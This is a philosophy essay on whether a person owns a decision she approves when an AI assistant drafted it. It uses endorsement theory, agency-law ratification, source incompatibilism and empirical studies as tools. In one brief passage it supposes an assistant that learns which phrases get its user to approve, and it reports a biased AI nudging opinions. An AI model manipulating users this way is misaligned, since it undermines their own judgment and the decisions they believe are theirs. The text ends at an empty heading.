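The claim that a person can endorse a proposal as fully as a desire needs the most defence, because Frankfurt's theory is about motives she already has, and a letter is not a motive. He says that nobody can want a desire to be the one that moves her unless she has that desire. If the woman already wanted the post, the letter gave her a chance to act on a desire she can endorse in the ordinary way. If reading it made her want the post, she can endorse the new desire, since the origin of a desire doesn't matter to Frankfurt. In both cases she endorses her own wish for the post, but endorsing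 that wish does not by itself cover the letter's starting date or its promise to give up her other work.

Watson's version handles this case better. He thinks that people mostly commit themselves to courses of action rather than to desires, and that they often come to value options they had never wanted before. They ask which option is most worth pursuing, and some of those options can come from other people. If a friend suggests a walk and I agree, after thinking it over, that it would be best, my judgment is no less mine because the idea was hers. I see no reason at this point why it should matter if the suggestion came from a machine instead.

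Drafts still differ from desires in two ways. A person usually has some idea of what she desires, but she can approve a letter without knowing half of what is in it. And acceptance can be the default for a desire but not for a draft. A woman who feels no resistance to a wish she has had for years is probably at ease with it, but she may feel no resistance to a letter because she hasn't read all of it.

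Frankfurt mentions one case in which a person endorses a motive without knowing what it is. A man admires someone so much that he wants to be moved by whatever moves his hero. Frankfurt treats this case as non-standard and does not discuss it further. A woman who wants to do whatever her assistant recommends is in a similar position. If it recommends moving to another city, she has plainly endorsed following the assistant, but it is much harder to say that she has endorsed the move.

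### Adopting an act in the law of agency

Courts have long had to decide when one person has adopted another's act as their own. In agency law, an agent acts on behalf of a principal. If the agent exceeds their authority, the principal can ratify the act afterwards, and the law then treats it as if it had been authorised from the start. Chapter 4 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) sets out the American rules. In *Ratification*, Deborah DeMott, who was responsible for drafting the Restatement, compares them with the rules of other countries.

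Ratification is an imperfect match for approving an AI system's draft because it follows the act, while the woman taps before anything goes out. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) also defines agency as a relationship between persons. The comparison is still useful because DeMott separates the rules meant to ensure that the principal really consents from those meant to be fair to third parties. The consent rules are clearly useful for a moral account of ownership, much more so than the rules about third parties.

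The principal must know all the material facts. DeMott illustrates this with *Siener v. Zeff*, a 2008 Colorado case. A lawyer for a man injured in a car accident settled the man's claim against the other motorist for $25,000 without his permission, cashed the cheque and disappeared with the money. The client applied to the state bar's fund for victims of dishonest lawyers, which paid him $25,000. The other motorist's insurer then argued that by keeping this money he had ratified the settlement. The court refused to accept this without looking further into the facts, because nothing he had signed said that taking the fund's money would ratify the settlement. He may have accepted the money without consenting to the settlement.

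This condition applies to endorsement too, because a person who is wrong about what a proposal contains has endorsed something else. The officer who approved the afternoon refusal did not know how heavily the claimant's two jobs had counted, and that was surely a material fact. But under the Restatement's rules on consent to an agent's disloyal conduct, the agent need not disclose facts that the principal has said she does not want to know. If the woman tells her assistant to spare her the details, she can reasonably be held to them, but the decision she owns is to take the post on whatever terms it comes with.

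Two other conditions concern consent. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model jury instruction, requires a "conscious and affirmative decision" to approve the act, so a distracted tap on a screen would not count. The principal must also have the legal capacity to consent. American law requires this capacity only when she ratifies, while English and Scots law also require it at the time of the original act. The American rule is the better model for ownership, because it matters whether the woman was barely awake when she approved the letter, but not what state she was in when her assistant wrote it.

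The rule against ratifying only part of a transaction does not apply to endorsing a choice. DeMott says that if consent were all that mattered, principals should be free to pick the parts they liked. Most legal systems forbid this when it would affect the third party, who would otherwise be bound to a contract he never agreed to. Likewise, the woman's tap commits her to everything in the letter, and the employer who receives it is entitled to hold her to all of it, including the starting date. But she may own only some of what it says. She can endorse the move, for example, while disowning the sentence about her lifelong admiration for the firm.

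The law's backdating of approval should not carry over either. It is a useful fiction for settling who owes what to whom, but a person who first endorses a decision on Saturday did not endorse it on Thursday.

### Endorsing, accepting for now, acquiescing and not objecting

The same tap can express different attitudes. A person endorses a proposal when she understands what it involves and judges, in light of her values, that it is the thing to do. She accepts it for now when she goes along with it but leaves the question open. She acquiesces when she has a doubt or has not made up her mind, but lets it through because resisting is too much trouble. A person can also fail to object without having any attitude to the proposal.

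Suppose the offer expires at midnight, and the woman approves the acceptance letter so that she can discuss the move with her sister at the weekend and withdraw if they decide against it. The decision to keep the job open is her own, and she has good reasons for it, but she has not yet decided to move. DeMott cites a similar legal example from the Restatement, in which an agent lends out the principal's money without authority and the borrower goes bankrupt. The principal acts on the loan by filing a claim in the bankruptcy to get the money back, but this does not release the agent from liability for making it.

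Acquiescence is harder to separate from endorsement. The officer may suspect that a refusal is too harsh and approve it anyway because her supervisor questions every reversal. She might then judge that approving it is, all things considered, the thing to do. Taken literally, Watson's formula seems to make this an endorsement, and she does own a decision to avoid trouble.

A useful test is whether a person's reasons for approving would have served equally well if the draft had said the opposite. The supervisor would have queried a reversal in either direction, so her reason would also have led her to approve a grant to the same claimant. We therefore cannot infer from it what she thinks he should get. The woman who wanted one fewer email to write would have been equally happy to send a letter turning the job down. By contrast, a woman who approves because she wants to live by the sea has a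 reason to accept the job that would not also be a reason to decline it. She passes the test even if the choice was so close that a good argument for staying might have persuaded her.

Frankfurt's remark about weary resignation need not count against this distinction, because he was describing motives that people find in themselves and have stopped fighting. A man who has given up on curing his impatience still acts from impatience. But a woman who gives up and lets the letter go may not want the post. By resigning herself, she accepts as her own a wish to be done with the matter, and that wish is about the letter, not the city.

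The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that when someone endorses her motives, even implicitly, her actions occur "with her permission, if not necessarily at her command". "Permission" also describes what an approver gives, but the word is too broad, because people sometimes permit things they think foolish. If owning a decision means that it expresses one's evaluative standpoint, then giving permission makes the decision one's own only when the permission is based on what one thinks of the decision.

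Approving of an act also does not make it a person's own unless someone did it on her behalf. I can approve of my neighbour's gift to the hospital without its becoming my gift. The American Law Institute reports a case in which the recipient of an unauthorised advertising text claimed that five companies had ratified it. The court held that a principal cannot ratify the act of someone who was not its agent. The woman's letter easily meets this condition, since her assistant wrote it in her name. The officer's drafts meet it less well because they go out in the agency's name, and she can adopt only the judgment that the agency should send them.

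### Learning how the choice arose

John Christman agrees that a person's own reflection determines what is hers, but he thinks it must take into account the history of her motives. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), he required, roughly, that she did not resist the process by which she acquired a desire, or would not have resisted it had she paid attention to it. In *The Politics of Persons* (2009), he asks instead whether she would feel alienated from a trait or value if she reflected on how she acquired it. By this he means that she would feel constrained by it and want to repudiate it, not merely judge it unfortunate. Her reflection must also be free of whatever distorted the way she acquired the trait or value.

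Christman's condition is about a person's traits and values, but it extends naturally to a single decision. Suppose the woman read the letter carefully, endorsed it, and learned a month later why her assistant had drafted an acceptance. She might learn that it had noticed her looking at flats in the city every night for a year. That would probably amuse her, and she would still see the decision as her own. Or she might learn that the employer pays the assistant's maker a fee for every post filled. If she then felt manipulated and no longer recognised the decision as her own, Christman's condition would count against it being hers, even though she had judged the move worthwhile and felt no resistance at the time.

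Frankfurt would not accept Christman's condition. He says that a person's present effort to manage herself is what counts, and "not the story of how we came to be in the situation". But Christman does not require her to have started the process, and the only standard he appeals to is her own. His condition therefore restricts endorsement rather than abandoning it. If she learned about the fee and did not mind, because she would have wanted the job anyway, the decision would still be hers.

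The condition is difficult to apply. By the time she learns about the fee, she may have made friends in the new city, and people who are happy with an outcome tend to excuse the process that led to it. She may also hate the job and blame the assistant for a decision that was entirely her own. The condition depends on how she would react to the process regardless of the outcome, and she may not be able to tell. Asking her beforehand is easier. If the assistant disclosed the fee above the two buttons, she could take it into account when approving or rejecting the letter, and her approval would be much better evidence that the decision was hers.

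### Which approvals count

An approval counts as endorsement if the person knows what the proposal commits her to, approves it for reasons specific to it, and would not disown her approval if she learned how the proposal was produced. She need not have thought for long or like every sentence. These conditions draw more on Watson than on the later Frankfurt, who would count some approvals they exclude as endorsements.

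The claims officer may own one decision and not the next. If she checks a claimant's income, finds it above the limit and approves the refusal, she owns that decision. In another file, she thinks the limit is too low but believes that officers should apply the rules as they stand. She can own this refusal too, because her belief about her job is part of her standpoint, though she does not own the limit. When she approves a draft to avoid her supervisor's questions, she acquiesces. When she approves one because it is ten to five and the summary looks like all the others, she does little more than not object. The afternoon refusal fails for a different reason, which is that she did not know what she was agreeing to, even though she may have read it carefully and sincerely agreed with what she saw.

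The woman is better placed than the officer to endorse a decision after approving it carelessly. Suppose she approved the letter on Thursday to clear her inbox. On Saturday she remembers it with alarm, spends the afternoon thinking about the salary, the sea and her father, and concludes that she does want to go. She could still write to the employer and withdraw, but she decides not to. From then on the decision to move is hers on any of these accounts, even though she hardly made a decision on Thursday. The officer's letters have gone out by then, and the officer is unlikely to see those files again unless somebody appeals.

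## Whether a decision must originate in the person

The woman spent Saturday afternoon coming to agree with an acceptance that her assistant had started. Someone who thinks decisions must start with the person will give this less weight, because agreeing with something is different from being its source. Philosophers developed this requirement mostly in the free will debate, which asks whether people could be morally responsible for their actions if determinism were true, so that the past and the laws of nature left only one possible future. Responsibility and ownership are different relations, so theories from that debate may need adjusting before they apply to approval, but they are the most careful accounts available of what being a source involves.

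### Having an alternative and being the source

The woman could have tapped "reject", but that option may not have given her enough control. In *Source Incompatibilism and Its Alternatives*, Timpe (2007) describes Kelvin, a professor who is deciding whether to go jogging or stay in bed and watch television. He goes jogging. His only alternative was that God would strike him dead at the moment of decision, and nobody would take that as a reason to praise him for overcoming his laziness. Timpe argues that alternatives matter only if the person controls which of them comes about, and that philosophers who try to explain this control end up talking about the source of the action.

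The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) introduces the idea of being the source of an action by contrasting picking up a cup of coffee, a movement the person produces, with her heartbeat, which happens to her. It then defines a stricter notion, on which a person is the *ultimate* source of an action only if some condition necessary for it originates with her, and nothing independent of her was sufficient for that condition. If determinism is true, events before her birth were sufficient for everything she does, so she is never an ultimate source. Source incompatibilists think that responsibility depends on being the source of one's actions, and that determinism would rule this out.

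### Kane on forming one's own will

Robert Kane thinks people can be ultimate sources, and explains how in his chapter of *Four Views on Free Will* (Fischer, Kane and colleagues, 2007). His central condition, ultimate responsibility, is that a person must be responsible for anything that is a sufficient cause or motive of her action. Suppose the woman's ambition and her love of the sea, given her circumstances, fully explain why she took the job. She is then ultimately responsible for taking it only if her earlier voluntary choices made her at least partly responsible for having those traits. It does not matter where she first got them, as long as she later influenced how they developed.

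Because choices earlier in her life can satisfy the condition, it does not require that she could have done otherwise when she acted. Kane discusses Martin Luther's "Here I stand, I can do no other". Even if Luther literally could not have done otherwise, Kane says, he acted of his own free will, provided that he had become the man who took that stand through earlier struggles in which he could have chosen differently.

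If those earlier choices also had sufficient causes, Luther must have been responsible for those causes too, and so on back to a time before he was born. Kane concludes that some choices must have no sufficient cause. He calls them self-forming actions, and thinks they happen mainly when a person is torn between things she has reason to want and settles which will count for more. Kane has spent much of his career arguing that an undetermined choice need not be mere luck.

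Kane's example of a free choice is close to the job offer. Jane has just finished law school and can join a firm in Chicago or one in New York. To think of her choice as free, she has to believe that both are open to her and that it is up to her which she joins. Kane does not say who first suggested either firm, and his theory doesn't depend on it. Kane (2009), in *Libertarianism*, says that free will requires the power to be ultimate originators of "at least some of our own ends", so Jane doesn't have to be the source of all her values.

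### Manipulation and the right kind of source

Derk Pereboom also thinks that responsibility depends on an action's source, but he denies that anyone is the right kind of source. He argues in *Living Without Free Will* that, according to our best scientific theories, factors beyond our control ultimately produce all our actions. He thinks that quantum randomness would not make us responsible, because it is beyond our control too. He concludes that nobody is morally responsible for what they do, though he thinks that we could accept this and still have morality and meaning.

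Pereboom's best-known argument starts with a man manipulated by others into doing something, and moves through a series of cases to a man who does the same thing because of ordinary deterministic causes. If the manipulated man is not responsible, and the cases don't differ in any way that matters, then the last man is not responsible either. *In defence of the Four-Case Argument* (Matheson 2015) reports that Pereboom significantly weakened the argument in 2014 because of a reply by Kristin Demetriou, though Matheson thinks he did not need to.

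Michael McKenna is a compatibilist, meaning he thinks people could be free and responsible even if determinism were true. In *Resisting the Manipulation Argument*, he works with the idea that a free person must be the "appropriate source" of her actions, and denies only that determinism would stop her from being one. He rejects the demand that she be the *ultimate* source because he thinks it merely expresses the feeling that determinism is a threat. Someone who doesn't already share that feeling has been given no reason to accept the demand.

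McKenna illustrates the problem of manipulation with an example from the philosopher Richard Taylor. A physiologist has wired a man up so that one button makes him want to raise his hand and another makes him want to squeeze the trigger of a rifle. The man does exactly what he wants, but he is a puppet. Some compatibilists reply that manipulated people always lack something that ordinary people have. McKenna thinks this reply is ill-advised and prefers to say that anyone who met all the conditions of a good compatibilist theory could be responsible, however she came to meet them. Taylor's puppet does not meet them. He satisfies the theory Taylor was attacking, but that theory required only that nothing get in the way of what a person wants.

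On McKenna's approach, whether a person is the source of an action depends on how she is functioning when she acts, not on whether the chain of causes began with her. He counts Frankfurt among the philosophers who take this approach. Endorsement theories are therefore one account of what makes a person the source of an action, and they disagree with Kane largely about how far back in the chain of causes to look.

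None of this makes approving a letter worse than writing one. If factors beyond our control produce everything we do, they produce the letters we write ourselves too. Pereboom's conclusion is about deserving praise and blame, and a decision can express a woman's values even if she deserves no credit for having them. Taylor's puppet is more worrying, but the physiologist puts the wish into the man directly, while the assistant shows the woman a letter and lets her decide. The two cases would be uncomfortably similar if the assistant had learned exactly which phrases get her to tap "approve".

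### The argument against approval

A critic of approval could use the source requirement as follows:

1. A decision is a person's own only if she is its source.
2. When she approves an AI system's proposal, the system is the source of what she decides.
3. So she is not its source.
4. So the decision is not her own.

The third line follows only if a decision cannot have two sources, which is doubtful, since two people can plan a holiday together. The bigger problem is that "source" is ambiguous. A person can be the source of the options, of the standards that make one option better than another, or of the choice among them.

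If the critic means that the options must originate in the person, the second premise is true, because the assistant came up with the letter. But then the first premise has little support, even from Kane. Jane chooses freely between two law firms whether or not she thought of either. Coming up with one's own options may be valuable for other reasons, but Kane's theory does not require it for free choice.

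If the critic means the selection, the second premise is true of some approvers and false of others. A person is the source of a selection when her judgment explains why one option went ahead and not another. This is true of the woman who wants to live by the sea, but not of an officer who would have approved a grant just as readily as a refusal. The officer's tap explains why a letter went out, but only the system explains why it was a refusal. She had an alternative, much as Kelvin did, because she could have reversed the refusal.

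Kane does require a person to have had some part in forming the character and motives behind her choice, which supports the first premise when it is applied to standards. Whether the second premise is true depends on whose standards determined the decision. The woman can judge the letter by what she already wants from life. In the afternoon refusal, the system's standard determined the outcome, and the officer did not know about it.

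So the argument succeeds against the officer's refusal but fails against a careful approver. Kane's own theory is about as demanding as a theory can be while allowing that some people are free. It requires the approver to be the source of part of the standards, and of either the selection or the character from which it follows, but it does not require her to draft anything.

### Strawson's regress

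The critic might respond with the stronger demand that a person originate everything that shapes her choice, including all the standards she applies to it. This demand leads to the conclusion of Galen Strawson's "Basic Argument" that moral responsibility is impossible. In Timpe's summary, moral responsibility requires true self-determination, meaning that a person is the cause of herself, but nothing can be the cause of itself.

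The argument starts from the premise that people do what they do because of how they are. To be truly responsible for what she does, the woman must therefore be responsible for how she is, at least in the respects that matter. If she made herself that way on purpose, she did so because of how she was before, so she must be responsible for that too, and so on. Kane accepts that this regress is a threat and tries to stop it with self-forming actions. Strawson thinks nothing could stop it, because adding chance to a person's history doesn't make her responsible for the result.

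If Strawson is right, nobody could own a decision if ownership required originating everything behind it. The woman would not own even a letter she had spent a week writing, because she did not choose the parents, schools and disappointments that made her want the job. The requirement therefore can't explain what is wrong with approving AI drafts in particular. Strawson was also writing about moral responsibility, and it would take a further argument to show that ownership requires so much.

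A more modest critic might ask only that the idea come from the person's own head, however it got there. This version avoids the regress and has some appeal. If the woman had thought of taking the job while in the shower, she would have done no more to produce the thought than she did to produce the letter, but it would probably have reflected something she cared about. That is why it would seem hers. Occurring to her wouldn't be enough, since an advertising jingle can do that too. And a friend who knows her well may suggest something that reflects her concerns better than anything she would have thought of that week.

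### Four proposals from other people

People have long made decisions by accepting what others propose, and these older cases help test both versions of the demand. In the easiest case, a diner orders from a restaurant menu. She did not invent the dishes and can order only what the kitchen makes, but nobody would say the chef decided what she had for dinner. Her own tastes and budget explain why she had the fish. A restaurant that serves one set meal is closer to the job offer, but she still decides to eat there if she has looked at the meal, thinks it worth having and could have gone elsewhere.

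A politician who delivers a speechwriter's words has a weaker claim to the speech than to the policy he announces in it. Suppose the speech includes a promise to close a prison. If he has read it beforehand and thinks the prison should close, the promise expresses his view, even though the speechwriter chose the words. If the speechwriter slipped the promise in and the politician first noticed it as he read it out, he has not decided to close the prison, although he has made a public promise and will have to answer for it.

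Who wrote the words matters more when they are supposed to show what someone went through to produce them. A man who sends his wife an apology his assistant drafted may really have decided to apologise. She can accept that and still think he should have found the words himself. Her complaint is fair, but she is objecting to the apology, not disputing that he decided to make it.

A minister who signs a civil servant's draft is in a similar position to the politician, except that his office makes him answerable even for drafts he barely reads. Good civil servants try to write what the minister would want, given the programme he came in with, so his standards shape the draft before he sees it. If he then checks it against that programme and signs, he has a strong claim to own the decision even though he wrote none of it. But the department may also still apply criteria it adopted under his predecessor.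 If he signs without noticing them, Parliament can still ask him to explain the result, and he may have to defend a policy he never held.

An arranged marriage with a right of refusal is a harder case. Suppose a woman's parents find a man they think suitable, the two meet several times, and her parents ask whether she will marry him. If she says no, they will look for someone else. She did not find him, and her parents had already rejected other men for their own reasons. Yet if she likes him, thinks they could be happy together and says yes for that reason, it would be insulting to tell her that the decision was really her parents', especially since many people who find their own spouses give the matter less thought.

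The case is difficult because her parents also brought her up. They may have taught her to value in a husband the very things they looked for in this one. That alone cannot disqualify her, since everyone learned their standards from somebody. What she has done with those standards since then matters more. If she has quarrelled with her parents over religion, kept their views about money and turned down a rich man who bored her, she has helped form the standards by which she accepts this one. If she has never had an occasion to disagree, or always expected to suffer badly for it, her "yes" is weaker evidence of what she thinks, even though she could have said "no".

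### Walton on the evaluative frame

In *The Decision No One Authored*, Walton (2026) considers what approvers of AI output must contribute, focusing on standards. Walton imagines a firm whose AI system ranks job applicants by how likely they are to be a "high performer", a target it learned from the firm's past hiring. A recruiter can override any ranking, and the firm can name her as the person who signed off, but she adopted a definition of merit she never examined. Walton calls such a definition, together with the aims it serves, the decision's evaluative frame, and argues that a person can fully control how a system is used without ever judging the frame.

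He therefore distinguishes two failures. In an attributive gap, no human is closely enough connected to an outcome to be responsible for it. In an answerability gap, there may be many people to hold responsible, but none of them exercised judgment over the frame. The recruiter's case is an answerability gap. The firm, the vendor and the recruiter all contributed to the result, but nobody asked whether "high performer" was the right thing to look for in this role. Walton predicts that the blame will then fall on the person who is easiest to replace, which is plausible, though he offers no data.

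Walton uses "authorship" to mean answerable judgment over the frame, not having shaped the content of a decision. He thinks people must exercise this judgment over the ends a system serves, the standards for its output, the checking and acceptance of that output, and the final form that someone stands behind. They can settle the ends and standards once, in advance, but must do the rest for each decision. A doctor who uses a system to draft her notes can meet all these requirements. Her profession set the standards, and she adopted them when she joined it. She corrects each draft against what happened during the visit and signs it before it enters the record.

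Despite his paper's title, Walton does not require people to originate their decisions. He writes that "authorship was never origination", and he answers the regress by saying that people make standards their own by adopting them. He presents this as an advance on Zeiser, who in his reading asks only that a person be in a position to endorse the values a system applies. Walton replies that being ready to defend a standard if asked is different from having faced the choice and made it. He is right. Even if the officer would have agreed to a rule about people who leave jobs had she seen it, that does not mean she decided to apply it.

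Walton's condition fits ownership less well in other respects. It allows someone other than the person deciding to have judged the frame. Suppose a director of the firm had spent a month considering whether "high performer" was the right target for this role and concluded that it was. The frame would then have an author in Walton's sense, although nothing would have changed for the recruiter. That might be enough to make the firm answerable to a rejected applicant. But it would not make the rejection express the recruiter's view of whom to hire if she had still never thought about the target.

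Walton's condition may also be too strict. He describes a system that sorts customer requests by how likely they are to escalate, using a definition that nobody disputes, and says that an operator who accepts the order may have authored nothing. If she understands the definition and follows the order because she thinks urgent requests should come first, it is hard to see what more authorship would require. Walton is an independent researcher who discloses that he runs a company selling AI systems, and his paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. He supports the condition with invented cases, so it depends on the strength of his argument.

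### The part of the demand that survives

A decision is a person's own only if standards that are at least partly hers explain why it went one way and not another. She need not have come up with the options, since people can make their own decisions when they order from a menu or accept an arranged marriage. Nor must she have originated everything behind the decision. If that were required, no decision would be anyone's own.

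She can have learned these standards from her parents or her profession, provided that she has had some part in keeping, changing or adopting them. Kane would add that some of her past choices must have been undetermined. This requirement may matter for free will, but it applies equally to people who write their own letters, so it gives no reason to treat people who approve an AI's proposal differently.

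This requirement is compatible with endorsement and makes the idea of endorsement more precise. The officer who applies an income limit she thinks is too low still meets the requirement, because her belief about her job explains why she allowed the refusal and why she would have reversed a grant. She doesn't meet it in the afternoon refusal, because a standard she didn't know about determined the outcome.

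Frankfurt and Kane would still disagree about one kind of approver. Suppose the assistant has drafted the woman's letters for years, always treating salary as what matters most. She has gradually come to agree, and she approves the job acceptance because the pay is good. Frankfurt would ask only whether she now endorses that motive. Kane would also ask how she came to have it, and his question seems better here. If she has sometimes rejected a draft because it put money ahead of her father or her friends, she has helped shape what she values. If she has approved every draft, it is hard to say when the assistant's standard became hers.

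## What is lost when the AI produces the options

A person can own a decision without having thought of the options, but she may still lose something by leaving that to somebody else. How much she loses depends on whether deliberation includes thinking of the options. If it does, the assistant did some of the woman's deliberating for her, and if not, it only gave her something to deliberate about.

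### Korsgaard on making oneself an agent

Christine Korsgaard thinks that people make themselves who they are by deliberating. A person can step back from any desire and ask whether it gives her a reason to act. To answer, she needs a conception of herself, for instance as a daughter, an engineer or someone who keeps her word. Korsgaard calls this conception a practical identity. A person who acts on it also makes herself that sort of person.

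Korsgaard's *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant* (2008) contrasts two pictures of the soul. In the one she finds in Hume, reason and passion fight for control. In the one she finds in Plato and Kant, they have different roles within a single system, like the branches of a government. An action is a person's own if it comes from this whole system rather than from some force working on her or in her. Korsgaard thinks that deliberation gives the system its unity.

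On this account, options at first seem to be only input to a decision, because the woman can ask whether to act on the letter just as she can ask whether to act on a desire.

But it is harder to say that the action comes from the whole person. Suppose she had started on Thursday evening with the offer and a blank page. She might have thought of her father and considered turning it down, or thought of her lease and wanted a later starting date. She might have remembered a friend who moved to that city and hated it, and called her. With the drafted acceptance, she only has to decide whether to send it, and her love of the sea might be enough to settle that. Thinking of options is one way a person takes all her concerns into account when making a choice. She could also do so by reading the letter and then asking herself how her father would manage.

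*Critical Notice of Christine M. Korsgaard Self-Constitution* finds Korsgaard's idea of a unified agent problematic. If owning a decision required perfect unity, few people would own even the letters they write themselves. It seems reasonable to require only that the woman's main concerns had some chance to affect what she did.

### Moran on making up one's mind

Moran (2004), in *Precis of Authority and Estrangement*, distinguishes two kinds of question people ask about their own minds. A person answers a theoretical question, such as "What was I about to do?", by discovering something already there, and a deliberative question, such as "What am I going to do now?", by deciding. To make up her mind whether something is true, she considers the reasons for and against it, not psychological evidence about herself. Moran thinks this ability involves taking responsibility for what she comes to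 believe.

He uses Sartre's example of a gambler who has resolved to stop. The gambler can ask how likely he is to keep his resolution, given his record. That is realistic, but it can also be a way to avoid deciding whether to gamble tonight.

The woman can make a similar mistake. An assistant that reads her mail and drafts the letter she would probably send has answered a theoretical question about her. If she thinks "yes, that sounds like me" and taps "approve", she has checked a prediction but hasn't yet made up her mind. To do that, she would have to think about the job and the city.

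On Moran's account, it doesn't matter who raised the possibility of moving, because the reasons for and against it are the same whoever suggested it. But it does matter which question she answers. "What am I going to do now?" leaves all her options open, but if the question about the letter is "Shall I send this?", she can answer yes or no without ever having considered what else she might do.

### Chang on committing oneself

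Sometimes a person considers all the reasons and they do not settle the choice. Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, argues that this can happen even when the person has all the relevant information and the options are not exactly equal. Suppose the woman cannot say that moving is better or worse than staying. If the two were equally good, any improvement to the new job would make moving better. But when she imagines a slightly higher salary, which would certainly improve the job, she still can't call moving better than staying. So the original options were not equally good. Chang calls such options "on a par", meaning that they are comparable although neither is better and they are not equal.

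Chang thinks that a person in this position can create a new reason to choose an option by committing herself to one of its features. For example, someone torn between philosophy and law might commit herself to the intellectual excitement of philosophy, and may then have most reason to choose it. She could also drift into one of the careers, as Chang says many law students do, because it is easier or would please her parents. Drifting is intentional and not irrational, but she doesn't stand behind anything about the option she drifts into.

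Approving an AI's drafts makes it easy to drift, because the AI has already written one of the two letters. It can also hide that the choice was hard. If the woman had tried to write the letter herself, she might have noticed that she was torn, but nothing in a single confident acceptance would show her that.

Her tap does not commit her in Chang's sense either. Chang distinguishes commitments from promises, which need another person to take them up. In the letter she promises the employer that she will start in March, and she can do that without committing herself to anything about the job. She may even say in it that she is excited to lead a team when all she wants is the sea. Someone who doubts Chang's view that an act of will creates reasons can still think that committing oneself to a life is different from drifting into it.

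### How options come to mind

None of these philosophers requires people to think up their own options, and some psychological work suggests that people don't deliberate much when they do so anyway. In *Generating Options and Choosing Between Them Depend on Distinct Forms of Value Representation* (2021), Adam Morris, Jonathan Phillips, Karen Huang and Fiery Cushman reported nine experiments with nearly 4,000 participants in the United States. They found that options tended to come to mind because they had been valuable in the past, even when this was irrelevant to the current problem. People then worked out which of those few options suited the problem. On this account, a cook whose guest is allergic to nuts would think first of her favourite dishes and only then rule out the ones with nuts.

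This makes producing options look more like input than like deliberation. But it also means that a person's ideas reflect her own history. The woman's ideas depend partly on what has worked well for her before, while her assistant's suggestions come from its training and whatever it has picked up from her mail.

Having more options does not always lead to a better choice. In *Take the First* (2003), Joseph Johnson and Markus Raab showed handball players videos of attacks, pausing each at a moment of decision. The players named the first move that came to mind, listed any others they could think of, and chose the one they thought best. Their first ideas tended to be better than their later ones, and players who listed more options tended to make worse final choices. Experienced players choosing a pass are not much like a woman deciding where to live, which she may have done only once or twice.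 Still, the experiment is a reason not to assume that a longer list from the assistant would improve her decision.

### What AI agents choose for people

In *The Basic B**** Effect*, Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025) tested how an AI agent's choices differ from a person's own. In their first study, GPT-4o chose between pairs of Facebook pages for 1,000 American users. Each user followed both pages in every pair, so a random pick from each pair served as a baseline for the user's own taste. A generic agent had no information about the user. A personalised agent received the user's age and gender, ten other pages the user followed, and a 20-line description that GPT-4o had written from the user's status updates.

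Both agents favoured popular pages, which made their choices less distinctive than the baseline. This effect was more than two and a half times as large for the generic agent as for the personalised one. Both also chose from a narrower range of topics than the baseline, and the personalised agent's range was the narrowest.

In the second study, 348 people each picked at least ten films, ten books and ten podcasts from lists of 150, and agents picked the same number for them. The generic agent's choices were again much less distinctive than people's own, but this time they were more varied. The personalised agent was given a summary of the person's ChatGPT history. Its choices were more distinctive than the person's own, but less varied on one measure and about equally varied on the other. The paper's subtitle says that using AI agents reduces both distinctiveness and diversity, which is more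 than the second study supports.

People with unusual or wide-ranging tastes also mostly did not get more unusual or varied selections from their personalised agents than other people did. The main exception was when the agent had seen the person's actual choices in the same category, such as the films she had picked.

The agents chose outright, with nobody to approve or reject their choices, so the studies show what an assistant might propose rather than what people would accept. In a setup closer to approval, some participants chose from lists that ChatGPT had ordered, either generically or for them in particular, while others saw the lists in random order. Matz and colleagues found that the order made almost no difference to how distinctive or varied people's choices were. But these participants could see all 150 items, whereas the woman sees only what her assistant has drafted.

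### Skill and values over time

Relying on an AI system's suggestions may gradually weaken a person's ability to work without them. Buijsman and colleagues describe research in which financial professionals reported knowing less about their customers, and less about how to work unaided, as they relied more on decision-support systems. Students who had used an AI tool to comment on each other's work wrote shorter and more generic comments once they no longer had it. As Buijsman and colleagues acknowledge, the student study did not look at long-term effects, so it may show dependence on a tool rather than a loss of skill. Their larger worry is that people lose both the skill and their confidence in it, and then object less often when the system is wrong.

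If options come to mind because of what has worked before, a person who rarely has to think of her own may also get worse at it. The experiments on option generation did not test this, but it seems likely for an officer who once decided claims from scratch. She used to think of asking a claimant for another document, but after a year in which that was never possible, it may no longer occur to her.

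AI suggestions can also shift people's values. Buijsman and colleagues describe an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people wrote about whether social media is good for society, with help from an AI system biased towards one answer. Their posts tended to follow its bias, and so did the opinions they gave afterwards. Only 10 percent noticed the bias when it matched their existing view, compared with 30 percent when it didn't. This is good evidence that suggestions can influence opinions without people realising, though it doesn't show that the change lasts.

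Buijsman and colleagues propose that a change in someone's values is authentic only if she could become aware of it, since otherwise she cannot judge whether it fits who she is. This helps with the woman whose assistant always put salary first until she came to agree. Her new view is more plausibly her own if she could have noticed the change and asked herself whether she liked it.

Their remedy is to give people independent work instead of having them correct the system's. They cite a study of breast cancer screening in which a radiologist and an AI system read the scans separately, and either could send a patient for further tests. This improved detection and saved work, and the radiologist kept practising the whole skill. The woman could similarly write down what she might do about the offer before opening the draft.

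### Decisions about other people

The officer's decisions affect people who have no say in how she makes them. Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that when a doctor or judge makes a decision that could change someone's life, that person is owed both a correct answer and somebody who makes the judgment their own, knowing what it will mean for that person's life. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight, and contrasts it with merely reporting what a system concluded. Without it, she thinks, the person is not respected as a fellow human being, even if every expert would have reached the same conclusion.

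Susienka also objects to judging people by statistics about others who resemble them in a few respects. In the afternoon refusal, for example, the claimant might mind that the system counted her two jobs against her because of a general pattern, when she wanted a judgment about her own case.

Susienka thinks the decision-maker also loses an occasion to question the rules, because people who apply rules to particular cases keep having to ask whether those rules are good. An officer who had to write "refused because you left two jobs" might stop and wonder whether she could say that to the claimant's face. If the system has already written a smoother version, she is less likely to ask herself that.

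The officer doesn't have to draft every decision herself. She can bear the weight of a refusal the system proposed if she reads the file, understands what the refusal would do to the claimant and endorses it. Susienka doubts that a power to override is enough for this, because reviewers are under pressure to conform and review puts more distance between them and the people affected. Susienka's argument is more convincing for decisions about claimants than for the woman with the job offer, who is deciding mainly about her own life and will feel the weight of her decision when she moves.

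### Discovery and justification

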